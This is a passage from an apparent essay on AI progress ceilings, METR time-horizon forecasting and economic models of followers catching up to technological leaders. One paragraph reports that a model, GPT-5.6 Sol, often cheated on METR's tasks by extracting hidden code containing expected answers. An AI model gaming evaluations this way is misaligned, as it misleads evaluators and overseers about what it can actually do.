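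The ceiling affects progress through r, which falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 0.6 halfway to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, and each doubling then takes 15% longer than the one before. After nine-tenths of the distance, each doubling takes more than four times as long as the one before. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below one, which happens after a sixth of the distance if r starts at 1.2 and after 72% if it starts at 3.6. Under the median assumptions, therefore, the slowdown begins long before software nears its limit, and most of the remaining improvement happens while growth is slowing. Followers on the same curve would already be catching up in proportional terms during that time.

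Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. They found a 57% chance that software would produce three or more years' worth of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of ten or more. The chance of three or more years' worth within four months was 41%. A year's worth of progress here means the recent pace from hardware and software combined, about a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years' worth is a factor of 1,000.

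A year's worth of progress is one order of magnitude, so ten years' worth is possible only if the ceiling is at least ten orders of magnitude away, which is true in 60% of the runs. The 18% therefore depends heavily on the distance to the ceiling. The 57% depends mainly on the speed of progress, because the ceiling is at least six orders of magnitude away in every run, which leaves room for three years' worth.

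The distance is also the part of the model that its creators trust least. They say it involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers" in the results. They estimated the distance from human learning to the ceiling by multiplying seven estimates. The largest is a factor of 10 to 100,000 for the brain's lack of data. A rule of thumb for AI models calls for about 20 pieces of training data per adjustable connection. By that rule, a brain with 10^14 connections would need millions of times as much experience as a person gets in 30 years. The other six estimates include better teaching material, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems. Multiplying all the low estimates gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14. The creators cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains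 might overlap.

There is little history to check this against. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest documented gain in training efficiency is about a factor of 100 over three years, for models as capable as GPT-2. They also say that r might fall much sooner than they assume, or might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, in which case growth would stay fast until close to that limit.

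### A ceiling located exactly

Nobody has proved a limit on how efficiently a machine can learn, but mathematicians can prove limits for narrower tasks. In late 2026 they proved one for matrix multiplication, which is one of the most common operations in computing and makes up most of the work in training AI. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that one can split each matrix into four blocks and multiply the matrices with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this within each block product reduces the number of operations to about n^2.81.

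The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Shortly before the result, Alman and Li (2026) wrote that researchers "frequently conjectured" it to be exactly 2.

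The conjecture was wrong. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI proved in October that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable and in November that no lower exponent is. The second proof works by contradiction. If an algorithm had a lower exponent, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum.

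The theorem shows that exact multiplication of matrices with n rows takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, for every n. With 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, while the school method takes a trillion. However much research a rival did, a better algorithm for exact multiplication at this size could use at most 2,000 times fewer of these operations than the school method.

In practice the advantage is far smaller. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit algorithm that comes as close to 9/4 as one likes, but its fixed overhead is so large that the algorithm is useless on real computers. The theorem also doesn't limit AI software as a whole, since a better AI system might need fewer or smaller multiplications, or only approximate answers. So the theorem is compatible with Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude, but those would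 have to come almost entirely from other improvements.

### A limit that wasn't there

A second result of late 2026, on the problem 3-SAT, went the other way. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^n attempts, which is more than 10^30 for 100 variables.

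In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some positive constant c. Better algorithms could still lower the exponent, but each extra variable would always multiply the work by at least some fixed factor above one. Researchers then used ETH, or a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

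The computer scientist Lance Fortnow acknowledged in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions of this kind, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Ten years later OpenAI's AI refuted ETH. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly

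2^(n × log log n/√(log n))

steps, leaving out constants. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. An AI model at Anthropic found its own refutation the same month, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with no human input on the core algorithm. By late November there was also an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

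The limits that rested on ETH have lost their support, although some may still be real. For example, ETH implied that checking every group of k people in a large network was essentially the best way to look for k mutual friends. That could still be true, but researchers now need a different argument for it. The algorithm also doesn't help with some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

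The practical limit hasn't moved. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods engineers already use.

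Within two months, experts turned out to be wrong in both directions. They had expected faster matrix multiplication than is possible, and they had assumed a barrier for 3-SAT that doesn't exist. Both problems are precisely defined, and specialists had studied them for decades. The ceiling on AI software is much less well defined, so an estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude could easily be wrong in either direction too.

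### Whether the limits are too remote to matter

At today's growth rates, the energy limits are centuries away, and other obstacles could stop growth much sooner. Davidson and colleagues say that diminishing returns or regulation could slow AI long before it reaches a physical limit. Earlier warnings assumed growth that didn't last. In 1969 the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, quoted by Balbi and Lingam, calculated that waste heat would rival the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Energy use has grown more slowly since, and at 2% a year that point is more than 400 years away.

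Fast growth greatly shortens the time left before a limit is reached, because that time depends on the logarithm of the distance. If a limit is ten times as far away as expected, growth can continue for another 116 years at 2% a year, but only nine years at 30% and a little over three at 100%. With fast enough growth, even the most distant limits are only decades away. The ultimate limits of computation that Seth Lloyd calculated are 125 doublings away, which would take 250 years if computers doubled in power every two years. Effective compute for AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace 125 doublings would take 38 years.

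This arithmetic doesn't show that growth will be fast. Software can improve within days, but energy use can grow 30% a year only if people or machines build power plants, factories and chips at that rate for decades. The recent tenfold growth also depended on rapidly rising spending on chips. AI might therefore reach a software ceiling soonest, and the position of that ceiling is also the least certain.

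For a given time lag between rivals, slow growth keeps the gap small but leaves the ceiling too far off to close it. Fast growth widens the gap, though it might then close within a few decades as the rivals approach the ceiling. How much harm the gap could do in the meantime depends on how far growth can go before it slows. Heat engines have only 1.6-fold room for improvement, so no leader can get far ahead of today's best machines. Where 13 orders of magnitude remain, the ceiling barely limits the lead until the leader is close to it.

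## Whether a plateau can be forecast before it arrives

A follower that hopes to catch up when the leader nears a ceiling would want to know when that will happen. Physical limits give only the latest possible date for a plateau, and for AI software the limit is mostly guesswork. Forecasters therefore often check whether progress has already begun to slow.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

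Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential. If E is the level that growth would have reached without any ceiling, the logistic level is

A = E/(1 + E/K)

where K is again the ceiling. As long as E is small compared with K, the ceiling makes almost no difference. Take two curves that start out together, one with a ceiling ten times as high as the other's. When the lower curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the higher one is only 0.9% above it. The gap is still only 10% when the lower curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, but 82% when it is halfway.

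Small measurement errors can also ruin an estimate of the ceiling. Suppose a logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and its levels at three equally spaced dates are about 9.9, 19.6 and 38.5. Three exact measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the calculated ceiling falls to 490. If it is 1% too high, no logistic curve fits the points, because the percentage growth rate seems to rise slightly.

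### METR's time horizon

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it would complete in half of its attempts. Length means the time a human expert would need, so the horizon measures how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works.

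METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it try each one several times. The tasks take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR then fits the formula

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is one, a model with a two-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 20% of the time. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model copes with longer tasks, not how models improve over the years.

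The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so growth was speeding up as of early 2026.

The measurement errors are far larger than 1%. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. In a review of its methods, METR says the uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. With an error that large, a forecaster with a single measurement couldn't tell a curve from one with a ceiling ten times as high until the lower curve had passed half its ceiling.

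The growth rate is more certain than the horizons, because an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human completion times. Such errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend.

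### A plateau fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it rises fastest and has reached half its ceiling, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR's estimates for leading models around then were 94 minutes (April) and 109 minutes (July), so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

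Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and each ability follows its own logistic curve. Reasoning ability counts only for models trained to work through problems step by step before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Because the parts multiply, fast gains in reasoning can hide a slowdown in base ability. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress would soon level off unless researchers found another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

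They compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between the curve and METR's estimates.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which depend almost entirely on the newest models. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for GPT-2 as for the newest model. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to success on individual tasks. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential curve becomes an ordinary exponential, so it could have matched METR's 340 if they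 had fitted it to minimise squared errors in the horizon. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they again say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

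METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them lead to very different ceilings. The three-point example above shows the same sensitivity, which undermines any confident forecast of a plateau. The lack of a visible slowdown is a weaker reason, because a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below a pure exponential, a gap METR's measurements couldn't detect. If the horizon had been doubling every 131 days, it would reach half its ceiling about 14 months later.

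Newer measurements exceed the ceiling implied by the single logistic curve. METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but that model isn't among their 15. Its horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had by then changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's score by 55%, but even after adjusting for a similar increase, 12 hours would be more than twice the ceiling.

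Forecasts of steady exponential growth were also too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, slightly above the long-run trend. By March, Cotra considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), but warned that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but by July METR's test could no longer measure the best models reliably.

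### When the test runs out

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest.

On a test scored from 0% to 100%, results flatten as models approach full marks, even if the models keep improving. A time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, has no maximum. But it becomes erratic once a model completes most of the long tasks, because METR has to estimate it from a few failures. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. It also drops, to nine hours, if METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. That change improves the model's results but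 lowers its horizon, because success on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is no higher than the horizon Opus 4.6 had in February, and the highest is more than twenty times Opus 4.6's.

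Another suite, which tests how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, had the same trouble. Its creators had predicted from data up to April 2026 that the time horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model nearly completes the suite.

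In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

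Growth may also be slower on ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Because Naam uses extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, the comparison is better evidence about the forecasts than about the test.

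Even a test with enough long tasks might show a plateau that is an effect of the units. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did.

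Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' underlying ability on a suitable scale, it matched METR's chart almost exactly. But they see no reason to expect the same relationship for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty rose steeply between one day and one week of human work, the horizon would level off there for a while, even if ability kept improving at the same pace. If difficulty barely changed over that range, a slightly better model could appear far more capable.

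### Forecasts that came too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that exponential growth must end but that forecasters tend to predict the end too soon. One example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing while actual rates kept falling. Another is a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar deployment with successive forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The forecasts repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, but annual installations kept growing. Alexander's main example is the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, though he treats it as their prediction of the likely future, which is a stronger claim than they made.

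Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they show that experts can make the same mistake for years, but not how often forecasts of a plateau fail. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of expecting growth to continue when it doesn't. Budyko's 1969 warning about waste heat assumed growth in energy use that didn't last, and Alexander cites the airspeed record as a trend that ended. The solar forecasts may also have failed for a reason unrelated to curve fitting. The agency's main scenarios rest on policies that governments have already adopted or announced, so they leave out later ones by design.

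### Lindy's law

For trends whose causes nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the life of the process. If it has lasted T years so far, then

chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under this formula, the chance that it lasts at least another two years is 7/9, or about 78%. The median remaining time is seven years, and the average is infinite.

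For every trend that ends, the rule predicts too early an end in the first half and too late an end in the second. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose rapidly from 1971 to 2004. Until mid-1987, the rule would have predicted too early an end, and in 2003 it would have given even odds of another 32 years of rapid growth. The rule is therefore automatically well calibrated for someone who asks at a random date, but it can't show which half of the trend they are in. Forecasters also don't ask at random. They usually take an interest in a trend after it has become impressive, which may make the second half more likely.

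An alternative to Lindy's law is to assume that a trend's age doesn't affect its chance of ending. The 23 periods of progress that AI Impacts counted in older technologies lasted 20 years on average. If trends ended at random at that rate, any trend would have about a 10% chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law gives 22% for a trend that is seven years old and 4% for one that is 50 years old. It is the better rule only if older trends are less likely to end, and 23 periods identified by eye are too few to show whether they are.

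The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, which would make the current trend about two years old and raise the chance of another change within two years from 22% to 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict the direction of a change.

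Lindy's law is most useful against claims that a trend is leveling off right now. For a seven-year-old trend, it gives only about a 7% chance of an end within six months. Alexander's main point is that someone who expects a plateau that soon needs evidence beyond the fact that all growth must stop.

### Forecasting from the mechanism

Alexander considers the rule a last resort and would rather understand what produces the trend. Epidemics show how much that can help. Suppose each infected person would infect two others if nobody were immune, and people who recover can't catch the disease again. New infections then begin to fall once half the population has had the disease. In a city of a million people, a forecaster could predict a turning point at around 500,000 infections when only 1,000 people had been ill. The case numbers alone would still look exponential then, so the forecaster would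 need to know the size of the population to predict the turning point.

Some inputs to AI have limits of this kind. If AI chips' share of the world's electricity can rise only about a hundredfold, as Davidson and colleagues estimated, it could double every year for less than seven years. Similarly, a company can't devote more than 100% of its computing power to training models to reason. Progress that depended on increasing that share would have to slow once the share stopped rising, even if the model's test scores had shown no sign of a slowdown beforehand.

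These calculations show when one source of growth must slow, but other sources may replace it. Software, for example, could keep improving after the electricity supply stopped growing. Ge and colleagues similarly conclude that their model's forecast depends entirely on whether there will be another breakthrough like reasoning. They say that only knowledge of the field can answer that. A forecast based on causes can also leave out the most important one. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and the lower prices increased demand. A forecast based only on current policies would miss much of this effect.

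For AI software, the most useful warning of a plateau would be a rise in the research needed for each further improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a rise inside a leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

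Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. The leading developer may therefore have the best evidence of an approaching plateau, and could see its progress slowing well before its rivals did.

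## How followers catch up by copying, and how often they have

A plateau helps followers whether or not they foresee it. When rivals develop separately, a plateau closes the gap because the follower is still making gains that the leader has already made. When the follower copies the leader, a slowdown also helps because the leader produces fewer new things to copy, so the follower can work through the backlog. Followers who copy benefit in this way even if progress has no ceiling, and even a slowdown from 3% growth to 2% helps somewhat.

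### The Nelson–Phelps model

The standard model of copying comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They were studying the gap between the best technology known at the time and the technology people actually used. Economists have since applied their equation to countries, with the leader's level in place of the best known technology. If T is the leader's level and A is the follower's, then

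dA/dt = c(T − A)

so the follower closes a fraction c of the gap each year. Let x be the follower's level as a share of the leader's. Copying raises x by c(1 − x) a year. The leader's growth, at rate g, lowers x by gx a year, because the follower's level becomes a smaller share of a larger total. The two effects balance when c(1 − x) = gx, which gives

x = c/(c + g)

The table shows where a follower settles if c is 5%. The last column shows how large the lead would be if the follower always stayed 17 years behind, as it does at 2% growth.

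| Leader's growth per year | Follower's level as a share of the leader's | Lead ratio | Time lag in years | Lead ratio with a fixed 17-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | None | 1 |
| 2% | 71% | 1.4 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 33% | 3 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 14% | 7 | 6.5 | 156 |
| 100% | 5% | 21 | 3 | 20 million |

Faster growth still widens the lead, but far less than it would with a fixed lag, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. Nelson and Phelps also tried a fixed-lag model but found it unsatisfactory because people adopt a new technique sooner when it is more profitable.

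The follower's eventual level relative to the leader depends only on the ratio of g to c. If the leader's growth rose from 2% to 30% and c rose from 5% to 75%, the follower would stay at 71% of the leader's level. So how faster progress affects an AI developer's lead depends on whether copying speeds up too.

The lead opens faster than it closes because the follower approaches its new relative position at a rate of c + g a year, where c is the rate at which copying closes the gap and g is the leader's growth rate. If the leader's growth jumps from 2% to 30%, the follower falls from 71% of the leader's level toward 14%, with half of that drop in about two years. If the leader stops growing once the follower is at 14%, the gap halves every 14 years, and the follower takes 43 years to reach 90% of the leader's level.

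A follower that only copies can never overtake. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, let the follower do some research of its own, which changes the result to

x = c/(c + g − g_own)

where g_own is the growth that the follower's research would produce without any copying. If that is 1% a year, the leader grows at 2% and c is 5%, the follower settles at 83% instead of 71%. If the follower's own research is as productive as the leader's, it catches up completely, even if the leader never slows down.

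### What sets the speed of copying

Nelson and Phelps argued that c depends on education. American farmers with more schooling adopted new methods earlier, probably because they could judge from farm journals and official advice which ones would pay. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded with them. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of this pattern might arise because prosperous and progressive farming families could also afford more schooling.

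In their model, education makes a lasting difference only if the leader's technology keeps advancing. Once the leader stops, a country with poor schools that closes its gap at 1% a year eventually reaches the same level as one with better schools that closes its gap at 10% a year, though the first country's gap takes 69 years to halve instead of seven.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron was more optimistic about countries that start far behind. His main proposition in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) was that backward countries often industrialised at a different speed and in a different way from advanced ones. They could borrow technology developed elsewhere and find substitutes for whatever they lacked. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, gives the main examples. German industry lacked capital, so large banks supplied it. In Russia, which was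 further behind, the state had to raise the money itself, partly by holding down consumption. Late industrialisers also tended to build larger plants and to put heavy industry before consumer goods.

These cases show that a country can raise its c without first acquiring everything the leader had, but not that being behind raises c by itself. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron deals mostly with successes, although many countries failed to develop, and gives too little attention to the groups competing to control the state. A government strong enough to force through industrialisation can also use its power for other purposes.

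Abramovitz's "social capability" covers much of what determines c, including schools and openness to competition. Abramovitz also gives a reason why a capable follower might not copy. American methods before 1929 saved labour but used a lot of capital and raw materials, and they paid off only at a large scale. They suited the United States, which had plentiful land and minerals and a huge market of people with similar tastes. Abramovitz argues that European countries, with smaller markets and fewer resources, had less to gain from them.

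Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, call this problem "inappropriate technology" and include it in a model of how firms adopt foreign techniques. In the model, weak schools, bad management and scarce credit also slow adoption, but none of these lowers a country's long-run growth rate. A country that adopts slowly falls further behind until it has so much to copy that it grows as fast as the frontier again, after which the lead ratio stays constant.

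Contact with a leader can also harm a follower. Abramovitz's example is Ireland, where cheap British cotton cloth ruined the linen industry and better-paid jobs in Britain and America drew away young workers. The simple equation, in which a larger gap always helps the follower grow, leaves out such effects.

### When distance makes copying harder

A follower that is very far behind may be unable to use the leader's technology at all. Benhabib and Spiegel represent this by multiplying the speed of copying by the follower's relative level:

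dA/dt = cA(1 − A/T)

This is the equation for logistic growth, except that the ceiling is the leader's level, which keeps moving. Copying is slow when the follower is close behind, because little is left to copy, and when it is very far behind, because the leader's technology is too advanced for it. The follower now settles at 1 − g/c of the leader's level. If c is 5% and the leader grows at 2%, that is 60%. If the leader grows at 5% or more, the follower's level falls towards zero as a share of the leader's.

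The two equations give very different results for a burst of fast growth. Suppose the leader has been growing at 2% a year, speeds up to 30% for 20 years and then stops. Under the original equation, the leader ends up seven times ahead, and the follower reaches 90% of the leader's level 43 years later. Under the logistic version, the leader ends up about 280 times ahead, and the follower takes 156 years to reach 90%. The follower eventually catches up in both cases, but under the logistic version the leader could do a great deal before then.

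Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be, because they calculated the threshold from the same data. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become more educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

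Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, try to explain why countries formed separate groups, which economists call convergence clubs. They start from the rise of modern research laboratories in the nineteenth century. In their model, only countries with enough skilled people can do modern research, and everyone else has to adapt what the leaders invent. The skills needed for either task increase as technology advances. Countries therefore end up in three groups:

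- Countries that do modern research grow together at the frontier.
- Countries that can only adapt technology grow at the same rate as the frontier in the long run, but at a permanently lower level.
- Countries that start too far behind grow more slowly forever, because their ability to adapt new technology erodes as the frontier moves away.

A country may have only a limited time to join the top group, after which it will not catch up even if it adopts the leaders' policies and institutions. Robert Lucas argued instead that the great divergence was temporary and that countries would join the growing group one by one. Both accounts fit a world in which some countries have caught up and others haven't.

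If the frontier stopped moving, the skills needed to use its technology would stop rising too. That should help even the countries in the lowest group, as long as their own skills kept improving.

Copying between companies can stop altogether. In *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2020), a follower's research costs rise with its distance from the leader, partly because it has to avoid the leader's patents. Their historical example is James Watt's steam engine. Several engineers improved on it, but their designs needed Watt's separate condenser, and Piazza and Zheng say none reached the market before his patent expired.

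In the model, leaders do extra research to get so far ahead that followers give up. The leader then stops innovating too, since nobody threatens its position. Growth in the industry levels off, but the gap remains. This slowdown results from the leader's dominance, so it does not help followers catch up. The mechanism is weaker between countries, because a government can refuse to enforce a rival's patents.

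### How followers overtake

Followers have sometimes overtaken the leader. Income per person in the Netherlands was about 50% higher than in Britain in 1700. Britain was ahead by 1820, but by 1950 the United States had an income per person about 50% higher than Britain's. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, attribute such reversals to the leader's success with older technology.

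In one model of trade, people learn by producing, and their experience spreads within a country but not abroad. This usually favours the leading country, which specialises in manufacturing while the other specialises in food, so only the leader gains experience of manufacturing. The leader's productivity growth slows as it runs out of things to learn, but the follower doesn't catch up because it isn't manufacturing anything. The leader therefore stays ahead until something disturbs the pattern of trade.

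A new technology can let a follower overtake the leader, even if it is worse than the old one at first. Suppose a British worker makes 100 units a day with the old method, and anyone who tries the new method makes 40. If British wages are three times American wages, switching would raise British labour costs per unit by 150%. But an American worker using the new method would have a labour cost per unit about 17% lower than a British worker using the old one. American firms adopt the new method, gain experience with it and eventually become more productive than British firms.

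No British firm has a reason to switch early, because it would bear the higher cost itself while the experience it gained would benefit all its British competitors. A government that foresaw this outcome could pay firms to switch, so the outcome depends partly on the government not doing so.

Brezis and colleagues add that overtaking is certain if each technology approaches a limit that the next one exceeds. A ceiling on the leader's technology then reverses the rivals' positions instead of making them equal. The model shows how a leader can lose its place, but it doesn't show when one will. In 1993 they thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's income per person, adjusted for prices, has since fallen further behind America's.

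### Britain's lead and the countries that followed

Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of a country pulling ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the United Kingdom, including Ireland, produced about 3% of world output in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. About half of that increase came from its population growing faster than the world's, and the rest from its income per person rising from twice the world average to more than three and a half times.

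Britain tried to prevent copying by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but the bans did not fully work. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built similar machines there from memory. British output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, but Britain's share of world output fell to about 8% while America's rose from 9% to 19%. Britain was not near any limit to growth when it lost its lead to America, a much larger country.

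In 1986 the economist William Baumol used Maddison's figures for 16 industrial countries to argue that this kind of catching up was widespread. The less a country produced per hour of work in 1870, the faster its productivity grew between then and 1979. The starting level alone accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the differences in growth.

J. Bradford De Long objected in 1988 that Baumol's sample was biased toward countries that had succeeded. Baumol used long records that Maddison had compiled for countries that were rich by the 1970s, so a country that was poor in 1870 could be in the sample only if it had caught up, as Japan had. De Long instead chose 22 countries that were already fairly rich in 1870, dropping Japan and adding seven others, including Argentina, Chile, Ireland and Portugal. Among Baumol's 16 countries, one that started 1% poorer in income per person had on average grown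 almost exactly 1% more by 1979, which amounts to complete convergence. Among De Long's 22, such a country had grown only about 0.57% more.

Errors in the old data could account for some of the remaining convergence. If an estimate of a country's income in 1870 is too low, the country seems to have started poorer and grown faster than it did. De Long calculated that errors of a plausible size could have produced most or all of that convergence.

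Abramovitz analysed the same 16 countries and admitted that the sample was biased. Among the 15 countries other than the United States, the spread of productivity levels relative to America's (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.5 in 1870 to 0.15 in 1979. These countries became more alike, but on average their productivity was no closer to that of the United States in 1979 than in 1870. They lost ground before 1950, especially in the Second World War, and made it up afterwards.

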